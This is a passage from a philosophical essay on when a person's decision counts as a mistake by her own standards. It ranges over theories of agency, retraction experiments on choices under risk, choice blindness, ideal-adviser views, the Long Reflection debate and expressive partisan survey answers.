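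She answers that actions can be more or less defective. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but it is a bad one by its own standard, because houses are for shelter. Similarly, a badly constituted person can act, but what she does is defective as an action. On this view, Mara can make a mistake as long as she is unified enough to have decided something. To decide anything, she needed some way of turning proposals into decisions, and by letting her fear bypass it, she failed to meet a standard that she had to have in order to decide at all.

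A harder case is an efficient version of Plato's tyrannical soul, in which one desire rules all the others. Suppose Mara's fear of bad news governs her whole life, and she plans around it skilfully, keeps only friends who don't ask questions and never wavers. She looks more unified than most people. Korsgaard says that when one part rules another, the resulting unity is a poor substitute for the unity of a whole that rules itself. But then unity requires more than parts that work together smoothly, and it isn't obvious that everyone who acts is committed to the extra requirement. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that the theory fails on its own terms over the problem of evil people. David Enoch had already asked, in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), why anyone should care about being an agent in such a demanding sense if she could be something very similar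 without those standards.

### Huckleberry Finn

Nomy Arpaly uses an episode from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to show what can go wrong when we side with the part of a person that has thought about the matter, as Frankfurt's addicts encourage us to do. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that anyone who helps a slave to escape is robbing the owner. His conscience troubles him until he decides to turn Jim in, and he paddles away from the raft to do it. But when two armed men ask him whether the man on the raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell them. He says that the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board, so they keep away. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

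Huck's lie is therefore akratic. In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the episode as a conflict between Huck's morality and his sympathy. Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She argues that he has come to treat Jim as a person and a friend during their time on the river, and that this stops him from turning Jim in. In her view, he responds to a good reason, although he doesn't recognise it as one and never concludes that slavery is wrong.

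She makes the same point about rationality in general in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post by an admirer of the book, quotes her claim that following one's best judgement would sometimes be "significantly irrational", while acting against it would be only trivially so. The mismatch between what the person judges and what she does is a trivial fault compared with the serious one in her judgement.

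Frankfurt, Watson, Bratman and Korsgaard all seem to imply that Huck went wrong when he protected Jim. He wanted his conscience to move him, he thought turning Jim in was right, he had a plan to do it, and his reason had made the decision. Watson might reply that Huck's conscience is only a habit of upbringing, like the horror a person may still feel at divorce. But that person no longer sees any justification for her attitude, whereas Huck does and would probably state it in a cool moment.

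A better reply is that these theories identify whose standard Huck failed to meet, not whether that standard was good. He failed to do what he had decided to do, but succeeding would have been terrible. This reply is fair, but anyone who makes it has to give up the rule that the reflective part is right whenever the parts disagree.

A rule that always favoured the impulse over the judgement would be no better, because most people who put off writing an essay don't have better reasons for delaying than they had for planning to write it. It matters whether the impulse responds to something relevant that the judgement left out. If Huck had lied only because men with guns made him nervous, he would have protected Jim by luck and would deserve no credit for insight.

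Suppose Mara still judges that she doesn't need a doctor, but one morning she rings the surgery anyway and feels foolish about it. The call is akratic, but it may also be a response to eight weeks of coughing that she had explained away. In that case, her mistake was the judgement, and if she followed a rule of always siding with her reflective part, she would hang up.

There may not even be a single reflective verdict to side with. Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that a person can make two best judgements when she acts, one more comprehensive than the other, and can rationally act on the less comprehensive one. She is still akratic, because she acts against the more comprehensive judgement. Mara might judge that she should stay at work, considering everything that matters to her as a colleague, but that she should leave, considering her life as a whole.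 The more comprehensive judgement has the advantage of taking more into account, but it can still be wrong if she leaves out the one consideration that matters.

### Minds in which no part rules

Some accounts give the decision to something other than the competing parts. Internal Family Systems is a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed from family therapy. According to *Book Review: The Others Within Us*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, its manuals describe a flawless Self, along with parts that have their own agendas and can overwhelm it. The client finds out what the parts want and bargains with them instead of fighting them. For example, a part that wrecks a client's relationships may be protecting her from another heartbreak like her first. It may agree to stop once she convinces it that she is older and can cope.

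*Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, a sympathetic introduction, explains how protective parts can go wrong. Some, called managers, keep a person away from whatever might set off an old fear. Others, called firefighters, try to shut the fear down once it has started. Both kinds succeed if the fear subsides, even if the danger remains. A manager might even stop someone from thinking about a threat. If Mara's fear exists to protect her from illness, it makes this kind of mistake when it keeps her from finding out whether she is ill.

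The Self is harder to use as a standard. If the Self has no flaws by definition, whatever Mara gets wrong must come from a part. To find out whether her Self wants her to see a doctor, we would have to decide which of her answers was good enough to be the Self's. Infante and colleagues' objection to the economists' inner rational agent applies here too, because we would be crediting the Self with conclusions we had reached ourselves.

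The evidence for the therapy in these two sources is weak. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* reports striking benefits for its author and several acquaintances, but found "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" beyond a few pilot and proof-of-concept papers. The *Book Review* mentions only some small early studies. Its author tried most of the techniques for meeting one's parts and met none, and suspects that many of the clients with the best results are severely traumatised and unusually open to a therapist's suggestions. Clients' reports are also an uncertain guide to what belongs to them. Robert Falconer, the therapist whose book is under review, says that a few parts claim not to be parts of the client at all, and he believes they are real spirits. Large trials could show that the therapy helps people without showing that anyone has a flawless Self, since talking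 to imagined characters could help for other reasons.

*The Mind as an Operating System*, a poster abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), describes the mind without a Self of this kind. A computer's operating system schedules other programs, controls what they can access and resolves conflicts between them, but doesn't do their work. On this account, the self is a similar way of governing partly independent systems, such as those for vigilance, valuation and enforcing norms. Agency requires this governance but doesn't require unity, and the feeling of being a single "I" results from governance that works.

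Such governance can run smoothly without being the person's own. According to the abstract, a decision is the person's own only if their "affective core" has access to the position from which decisions are made. The worst failure is therefore capture, in which a pattern absorbed from parents or culture, or built up as a defence, governs in the person's place and shuts out the core. The person may feel coherent and authentic throughout. The main example is a successful person who systematically harms others, tells their life story as if they had done nothing wrong, and feels no distress.

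This could explain what is wrong with the Mara whose fear has efficiently organised her whole life, but that depends on what the affective core is. Her dread is an affect, so one critic could say that her core is in charge when she stays at home, and another could say that a defensive pattern has captured her. The abstract predicts that brain activity and behaviour will vary with a person's type of governance and not with their psychiatric diagnosis. It reports no data, so we can't yet use this prediction to choose between the two descriptions of Mara.

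The accounts disagree about when Mara, by staying at home, fails a standard of her own:

| Account | Staying at home is Mara's own mistake if … |
|---|---|
| Whichever process wins | it fails to keep bad news away |
| Frankfurt | she wanted a desire other than her fear to move her |
| Watson | she values her health more than being spared bad news |
| Bratman | it goes against a policy that organises her life |
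| Korsgaard | her fear made the decision instead of only proposing it |
| Arpaly | she had better reason to go, whatever she judged |
| Internal Family Systems | a protective part overrode her Self |
| Governance account | a defensive pattern shut out her affective core |

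## Whether later correction shows an earlier mistake

Frankfurt, Watson and the others look for Mara's standard at the time she decides to stay at home. It might be simpler to wait and ask her. On this proposal, a judgement is a mistake if the person would retract it on reflection, meaning that they would later judge it to have been wrong. We then don't have to decide which part of Mara should rule the others, or measure her against a standard she has never accepted. She made a mistake if she thinks it over and concludes that she should have gone to the doctor, but not if she would do the same again.

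The sceptic objected that a later verdict may come from a rival part of Mara and be no more hers than the earlier one. A defender of the proposal can answer that Mara knows more when she reflects. She can consider her earlier judgement, her reasons for it and whatever she has learned since, whereas her fearful judgement drew on very little. Economists have tested this idea on choices between gambles, starting with a famous retraction.

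### Allais's gambles

In Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between imaginary gambles. Savage later discussed a version in which a player draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
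| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because they would rather have $500,000 for certain than run even a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10% chance of the larger prize seems better than an 11% chance of the smaller one. Savage had the same preferences at first.

These preferences break the theory that Savage himself defended, on which a person should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the gamble with the highest total. If *u* is the value of an outcome to the player, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

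*u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*($500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0)

Subtracting 0.89 *u*($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0)

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 gives the same line with the sign reversed, so no values of *u* fit both preferences.

Savage then noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4. He thought they should therefore make no difference to either choice, a rule he called the sure-thing principle. On the first eleven tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Savage decided he preferred the $500,000 on those tickets, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

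Allais saw no error to correct. Someone who picks gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed fortune, while someone who picks gamble 4 would probably have won nothing anyway. If certainty is worth something in itself, tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they help make gamble 1 certain. Savage was also an unusual subject, because he had a theory to defend.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented 29 people with similar gambles. They gave those who had violated the principle an argument for following it, and those who had followed it an argument for Allais's position. Few people changed their minds, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The group was small and the gambles were imaginary. However, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse confirmed the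 finding by modern standards. Humphrey and Kruse paid 147 people according to their choices. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 switched to following it after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to violating it after reading the argument against it.

If whatever people retract is a mistake, the first group was wrong to violate the principle and the second was wrong to follow it. Both can be true, because people may have different standards. But each group read only the argument against what it had done, and some members might have switched back after reading a reply.

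### Choosing the rule before the gamble

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people break rules they accept. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about the rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries whose details the participants didn't know. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied for them or to make the choice themselves.

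Six of the rules were standard axioms of choice. Transitivity, for example, rules out circular preferences like Mara's between the doctor, work and bed. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are available. The independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's principle, requires someone who prefers A to B to still prefer A when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as preferring C to A after preferring A to B and B to C.

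The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the axioms in such choices. Finally, the participants saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had selected. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither.

About 85 per cent of people selected any given axiom as one they wanted to follow, and about 10 per cent selected its opposite. Those who had selected an axiom still broke it 30 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The next table shows what people did about the conflicts, including those from a second experiment with 500 people online.

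| Rule in conflict with choices | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

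Nielsen and Rehbeck count breaking an axiom as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding what the axiom and the choices imply. By this test, nearly half of the conflicts in the laboratory involved a mistaken choice, and another 13 per cent involved a mistake in selecting the axiom. This gives the retraction proposal some support, because people do accept general standards, fail to meet them without noticing, and then side with the standard even though nobody tells them to.

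More than a third of the conflicts are harder to classify, because people kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. Perhaps they saw no need to obey a good rule every time. Or they may have been tired, since they left 31 per cent of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity and 40 per cent at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, and so had more conflicts, the figures were 33 and 65 per cent. If inattention can both cause a mistake and stop a person from correcting it, the fact that she left a choice unchanged doesn't show that it was right.

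### Whether people only wanted to look consistent

People who see that their answers conflict may change one just to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce this pressure by using neutral wording and letting people resolve the conflict in either direction. The opposite rules also help test for it. If people only wanted to look consistent, or to please an experimenter, they should be as willing to change their choices to fit an absurd rule as to fit a sensible one. In the laboratory they were less willing to do so for the absurd rules. When they made everything consistent, they did so by changing their choices 79 per cent of the time for the axioms and 36 per cent of the time for the opposite rules.

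A wish for consistency therefore can't explain all the revisions, but judging by the 36 per cent, it explains some of them. It may explain much more in the online experiment, which covered only independence and in which people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts and to fit its opposite in another 31 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier choices by less attentive people. Even so, independence is the axiom closest to the one Savage corrected himself to satisfy, and these revisions are poor evidence that other people agree with him.

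Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They found robust evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a smaller effect. Bayle and colleagues suspect that some of the other axioms are too complicated for people to recognise their own violations, even after an explanation. If so, the lack of retractions doesn't show that people reject those axioms.

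Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment and got a different answer. They left out the absurd rules, which may have made the axioms look good by comparison. They also let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no axiom, and chose lotteries where someone might have a reason to break one. In one example, both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first also offers a 42 per cent chance of €9, and the second a 38 per cent chance of €9, so the first has better odds. But a single random number determines both results, and whenever the second lottery pays €30, the first pays nothing. A person who dreads the regret of missing that €30 may prefer the second.

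About a quarter of the behaviour patterns in this experiment were violations of the axiom that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify. In roughly 70 per cent of these, people kept breaking the axiom and in the end didn't endorse it. In the other 30 per cent, they changed their choices and endorsed it.

The two experiments use different lotteries and count different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it hard to say what a person "would retract on reflection", because the answer seems to depend on which rules she has seen, how the lotteries look on the screen and whether anyone has pointed out a reason to regret her choice. We can still learn something from a retraction if we know what prompted it. Savage changed his mind after noticing a real feature of the tickets, which is a better reason than wanting his answers to match. He and Allais disagreed about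 whether that feature should have mattered to him.

### Cohen's defence of human reasoning

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that no experiment could show people to be irrational in any deep way. In 1981, he argued that the norms psychologists use to mark people's answers wrong come from ordinary people's intuitions about which conclusions follow in particular cases. Theorists collect these intuitions and look for principles that fit them, much as linguists work out the grammar of English from the sentences English speakers find acceptable.

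Psychologists describing people's basic ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, have to rely on the same intuitions, so the norms and the competence must agree. Cohen thought that discovering a fault in human competence in reasoning would be as odd as discovering that English speakers have always been wrong about English grammar. People still give wrong answers because they are distracted, forget a premise, are misled by how a problem is presented, or have never learned the relevant mathematics. Sometimes the psychologist has applied the wrong norm. But an experiment could reveal only faults of performance, which are closer to Reason's slips than to his mistakes.

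If Cohen is right, the retraction proposal looks safer, because people who reflect carefully return to the standards set by their own competence. But Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had argued in 1980 that a bad rule can survive reflection. A gambler who thinks black is due may, when asked, endorse the principle that luck evens out and find that it fits his other intuitions about chance. The comparison with grammar is also limited, because English speakers alone determine what counts as correct English grammar, whereas a gambler who pays extra to bet on black will lose money in the long run, however many people share his intuition.

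Keith Stanovich and Richard West responded to Cohen in 2000 with evidence about how people differ. They found that people who did well on one reasoning problem tended to do well on others and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. If wrong answers were only chance lapses, people who got one kind of problem wrong would be no more likely than anyone else to get another kind wrong. Stanovich and West also developed Slovic and Tversky's suggestion that people who understand a principle better should be more willing to accept it. If the most able people give the answer that textbooks call correct, that is some evidence that the textbooks are right.

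Cohen could reply that lapses needn't be random. Someone with a poor memory could do badly on many problems even if the rules they reason by are sound. Stanovich and West accepted that limited capacity explains part of the pattern, but found that thinking styles, such as a willingness to consider opposing evidence, predicted some of the differences that ability didn't explain. Another objection is that schools teach the textbook norms and also prepare students for tests of ability, so people who score well on those tests may also be more likely to follow the norms, whether or not the norms are right.

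The ability of the people who accept a norm doesn't settle the dispute about independence either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were slightly more likely to select the axiom, but this link disappeared once Nielsen and Rehbeck accounted for how well people had understood the instructions. When the axiom conflicted with their choices, people with below-average scores changed the choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed the choices in 27 per cent and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent, which gives Savage's view little support if more reflective people are better judges.

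### Defending choices one never made

To retract a judgement or stand by it, a person needs to know what she judged. In 2005, the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and two colleagues showed how easily people can be wrong about this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one.

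People noticed the switch at the time on about 13 per cent of these trials. Johansson, Hall and colleagues counted no more than 26 per cent even when they included cases where someone said afterwards that they had suspected something. On the other trials, people explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected seconds earlier, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

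A person who accepts the wrong photograph may simply have no firm preference between two similar faces. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the trick with moral opinions. People filled in a survey on a clipboard that secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites, and then explained their answers aloud. They missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said they believed.

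Some of these people endorsed a moral claim and its denial within a few minutes. If endorsement on reflection were enough to make a judgement correct, both would be correct. One can reply that answering an interviewer involves little reflection, and that people might be less willing to defend a switched answer if they had held their original view for years. Still, someone who finds good reasons for an earlier judgement may be inventing them as she speaks. If Mara's friends told her that she had always been sensible about doctors, she might explain at length why.

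A person can also be wrong to take back a judgement. Huckleberry Finn lied to armed men to protect Jim, and afterwards felt that he had done wrong. If a mistake is whatever a person later takes back, his lie was a mistake, and it would stop being one only if he came to approve of it.

### Ideal advisers

A defender of the proposal can say that Huck and the people in the survey hadn't reflected well enough. Peter Railton and other philosophers have suggested judging what is good for a person by what a better-informed version of her would want for her. On this view, Mara's decision to stay at home is a mistake if a Mara who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly would retract it on her behalf.

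This works well for the state of her lungs, because such an adviser would know whether she is ill. It is harder to see how the adviser would compare whole lives. David Sobel objected in 1994 that to compare two lives fully, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing any other way of living, and somebody who remembers several other lives can't have that experience.

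If the adviser tries out the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how the later ones seem, so her verdict may depend on the order. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she then has to compare them from some point of view, and it isn't clear whose. Sobel also worried that the adviser might see the real person's ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and recommend death.

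Railton's theory partly meets this last worry, because the adviser has to say what she would want if she were about to become the ordinary person again. But Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that learning so much would change the adviser's character as well as her knowledge. For example, a timid person may be unable to appreciate an adventurous life vividly while she remains timid. If Mara would have to become somebody else to understand her options, she can reasonably ask why that person's opinion should count as her own corrected view.

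These objections are weaker in small cases. Mara can find out that she was wrong about her cough from an X-ray and some facts about treatment. She doesn't have to live every possible life to do so, and what she learns is unlikely to make her a very different person.

### Factors and hypnosis

Reflection can also fail because the people doing it are flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it should aim for before taking irreversible steps. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) thinks this name makes it sound as though all we lack is time to think. The human flaws Dai lists include being bad at philosophy, not realising this, and being easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. Dai concludes that people are not yet fit to build very powerful technologies, including AI, and that correcting the flaws will take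 a long time and may not succeed.

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that a reflection process must lead someone to their true values, even if they endorse the process. If the process begins with learning a lot of facts, the order matters, because each thing a person learns affects how they understand the next. Someone who starts with Western philosophy might end up with different values from someone who starts with Eastern philosophy or world history, and a perfect memory wouldn't obviously prevent this.

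In the commenter's analogy, I ask you to find the prime factors of an enormous number by any method you like. You soon find 2 and 7. After a century of computing you have found no others, so you propose 2, 7 and whatever is left after dividing by them. I tell you that this is wrong and give you another factor, which you check by division. You use it to propose a new answer, which is also wrong. Then I offer you more information, written on a pocket watch, and hypnotise you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and you thank me for the information.

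Both times, you retracted your earlier answer and endorsed a new one. The first retraction was an improvement, because the factor I gave you divides the number. The second made things worse, although it may have felt the same to you. We can tell them apart without asking how convinced you are, by multiplying the proposed factors and checking whether the result is the original number.

Another commenter replied that values may not work like this. An enormous number has the same prime factors whatever method people use to find them, so we can judge one method better than another. But on a view that goes back to David Hume, a person's values are whatever comes out of a process of reflection that she endorses, and there is no separate answer that the reflection could get wrong. The commenter was less sure how people choose that process, and thought that choosing it might partly be a way of discovering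 who they are.

This reply still allows for mistakes about values. A person can go wrong by leaving the process she had endorsed, as when hypnosis gives her new values, since hypnosis probably wasn't part of that process. But on this view she can't follow the process properly and arrive at the wrong values, which is hard to accept if her preferred process includes joining a cult. The first commenter thinks that values can develop in several legitimate ways, but that a good process should still reject slavery and avoid cults. This seems sensible, though it brings back a standard that doesn't depend on the process.

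The question of whether Mara's lungs are healthy is like the factorisation, but whether a few months of peace are worth some risk to her health may be more like the case in the reply. A third commenter in the discussion distinguishes between wanting something beforehand, enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards. If retraction decides what was a mistake, approval afterwards always overrides the other two. Mara may have wanted the quiet months and enjoyed them, and it isn't obvious that her disapproval next year should cancel both.

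### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

Ord joined the discussion and was more hopeful than Dai. He pointed to the progress of the last three thousand years, often made in very difficult circumstances, when few people were free to think about such things. He believes that "we should get there" if we remove the traps humanity could get stuck in and allow enough time, ideally thousands of years. Dai's hope rests on the same history, but Dai finds the progress mysterious and fears that people could lock in the wrong values or stop too early out of overconfidence.

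History is weaker evidence of earlier mistakes than it looks, because we judge progress by the values it produced. Almost any society will see the changes that led to its own values as corrections. A commenter in the same discussion considered holding humanity to the values of 2026, in case some destructive ideology takes over, but noticed that past civilisations with the same idea would probably have made permanent the rule that wives must obey their husbands. Another commenter thought that most of the improvement was fake, and that people behave better in public because they may be filmed and do without slaves because they have machines.

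In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mainly researchers at Google DeepMind, discuss how AI should fit into human societies. They reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias will eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to the axiom about parallel lines in geometry, which one can replace without contradiction. Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, they picture moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colours rather than seeing some deep truth more clearly. They therefore treat lasting disagreement as a normal condition that people manage with courts, customs and negotiation, not as a sign that somebody has made an error.

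Leibo and colleagues support this by pointing out that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. But nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions, so neither these disagreements nor Ord's three thousand years show what would happen if they did. Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that people would converge on what we would ordinarily call facts, because standards of evidence vary between cultures too. This goes too far in the case of the cough, since a culture's standards don't affect how fast a tumour grows. Elsewhere in their essay, they allow that better information and discussion can settle some disagreements, which is more plausible.

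Agreement wouldn't prove that people had got anything right, since everyone might have looked at the same pocket watch, and lasting disagreement wouldn't prove that nobody was wrong. Suppose two copies of Mara learn the same facts in a different order and then reflect for as long as they like. After the X-ray, they should agree about whether she was ill and whether eight weeks of coughing was a good enough reason to find out. They may still disagree about whether the quiet months were worth the risk. Ord would presumably suspect that at least one of them hadn't finished thinking, while Leibo and colleagues would see no reason to expect more thinking to help. If the disagreement never ended, one copy would retract the decision to stay at home and the other would stand by it, and neither could show that the other was mistaken just by reporting her own conclusion.

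## Judgements shaped by rival groups

Unlike the two copies of Mara, other people sometimes have something to gain from each other's errors. Groups compete for members, votes and customers, and they can benefit from someone's belief whether or not it is true. Suppose Mara mentions her cough at dinner, and four friends tell her in nearly the same words, but for different reasons, that she doesn't need a doctor.

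Ben believes it. He has heard it from the others for years, and when he disagrees with them he assumes he has missed something. If Mara is ill, his belief is false. Whether it also goes against his evidence depends on how reliable the others are, because it is normally sensible to trust several people who agree.

Carla doesn't believe what she said. She saw a doctor about her own cough last winter and told nobody. Her remark is an expressive answer, given to show loyalty rather than to report what she thinks. Her judgement about coughs is sound, but Mara may form a false belief if she takes the remark as advice.

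Dan believes it but has never checked whether it is true. The belief keeps him popular, because the group laughs at people who are quick to see a doctor. If the belief is false, he is wrong by the standard of truth and probably by the standard of evidence, even though it serves him well socially.

Elif believes it because a man who sells herbal cough syrup showed her invented figures about the harm doctors do. The seller has made no mistake, since he knows the figures are false and he got his sale. Elif's belief is an error, but it is her mistake only if she could have recognised that he was deceiving her.

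These cases are hard to tell apart by listening. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several assistants posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, while people judging alone almost never made this error. They repeated it much less often when they could write their answers privately. Some told Asch afterwards that they had come to doubt their own judgement, as Ben does. Others, more like Carla, had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out.

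### Conflict and mistake

In 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander popularised a contrast, which he credited to a Reddit user, between two ways of explaining why societies go wrong. Mistake theorists think that people mostly share goals but are bad at achieving them, while conflict theorists think that people's goals are incompatible, so somebody usually benefits from a problem. Jeremy Bentham, who hoped to calculate which policies would do the most good, was closer to a mistake theorist, whereas Karl Marx, who blamed society's ills on class struggle, was a conflict theorist.

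The same contrast applies to one person. Someone who keeps failing to write an essay may want to write it but not know how to make herself start, or she may want to write it less than she says. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson favour the second kind of explanation in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people often act from selfish motives and hide these from themselves, because not knowing about them makes it easier to look good to others. For example, they think people seek and provide medical care partly to show that they care about each other. If that is right, a family that insists on a useless treatment may still succeed in showing its devotion.

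Hidden motives are as easy to invent as extra selves. Simler and Hanson's explanation is therefore informative only if the motive predicts something else, such as the family losing interest in the treatment when nobody can see what they do. The two explanations can also both be true, since a person can want status and pursue it badly.

Choosing the wrong explanation can be harmful. In the earlier example, a woman's work part and rest part keep a truce on Sundays. If each part copies what the other did last time, and one spoils the other's time by accident, the other retaliates the next week and the feud continues. With occasional accidents on both sides, two parts that follow this rule end up cooperating only about half the time. They do better if they retaliate only nine times out of ten, because occasionally letting an offence go ends the feud.

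The explanations also suggest a test. A person who gets something wrong on purpose should change her behaviour when the rewards change, but a person who lacks the information can't. Political scientists have used this idea to find out whether people believe what they tell pollsters.

### Paying people to be accurate

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1 per cent in 1980 to 5.5 per cent in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, over 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have been misinformed, or some may have known the truth and not wanted to give Reagan credit.

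Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, describe the choice with a simple model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a Democrat thinks that the answer flattering her party has a probability *p* of being true. She gets some satisfaction from giving a true answer, which we can count as 1. She gets a further satisfaction *c* from cheering for her party, and a payment worth *I* if her answer is correct. She gives the flattering answer when

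*c* ≥ (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*)

If *p* is 0.2 and nobody pays her, the right-hand side is 0.6, so she cheers if cheering is worth 0.7 to her. A payment worth 1 raises the right-hand side to 1.2, so she gives the answer she thinks is true. But if she has no idea which answer is right, *p* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero whatever the payment, so she has no reason to stop cheering. Payment also has no effect if she sincerely thinks the flattering answer is more likely to be right.

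Bullock and colleagues found that paying participants for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 55 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in another. When they also paid some participants for admitting that they didn't know, the gap was about 80 per cent smaller than without payment. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, point out that nearly half of the answers in this group were "don't know", which Bullock and colleagues scored as the middle of the scale. This scoring narrows the gap without showing what those people would have guessed.

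In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) surveyed 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008, they asked others, who were not paid for correct answers, to answer as accurately as they could. Without payment or this appeal, 39.6 per cent of partisans' answers were wrong in their party's favour and 28.1 per cent were wrong in the other direction, a difference of 11.5 points. With payment, the difference was 6.1 points. In the 2008 survey alone, the difference was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal, so the appeal worked about as well as payment.

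The partisans who knew most about politics showed the most bias without these incentives, but with the incentives they were if anything less biased than the others. This suggests that many of them knew the facts but weren't using them.

### What the payments show

Some survey respondents seem to misreport what they know. After Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of both crowds and asked which was larger. About 15 per cent of Republicans picked the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats, although Republicans could probably see the difference just as well.

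Most questions have less obvious answers than one about a photograph, and payment may also make people think harder. A Republican who hasn't looked up the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because a Democrat is president. With money at stake, he may also remember that his sister easily found a new job. In that case, his unpaid answer was sincere but didn't match what his own information supported. He made the kind of error that David Lewis made about Nassau Street, except that party loyalty affected which fragment of his beliefs came to mind.

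Another objection is that paid participants may give the answer they think the experimenter believes instead of their own. Someone who thinks the official unemployment figures are fake may still give the official figure for $2. The appeal for accuracy in Prior and colleagues' survey counts against this, because it offered no reward for matching an answer key. But a similar appeal had no significant effect in Bullock and colleagues' work.

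Matthew Graham, a political scientist, avoids part of the problem by paying people for correct predictions, because nobody can look up the answer and the experimenter doesn't know it either. PsyPost reported in November 2025 that he had tried this with economic predictions after Trump's election win and found no evidence of expressive answers. In another experiment, paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' inflation expectations by about 70 per cent, so the design alone doesn't explain Graham's result.

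Graham also reanalysed two decades of this research in a 2026 article, which PoliSciData summarises. The 44 studies used payments, appeals and several other methods to discourage expressive answers. On average, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 19 per cent of the scale without these methods and 14 per cent with them. Paying for correct answers reduced the difference more, by about a third. If expressive answers came from loyalty, strong partisans should give more of them, but Graham found little sign that they do.

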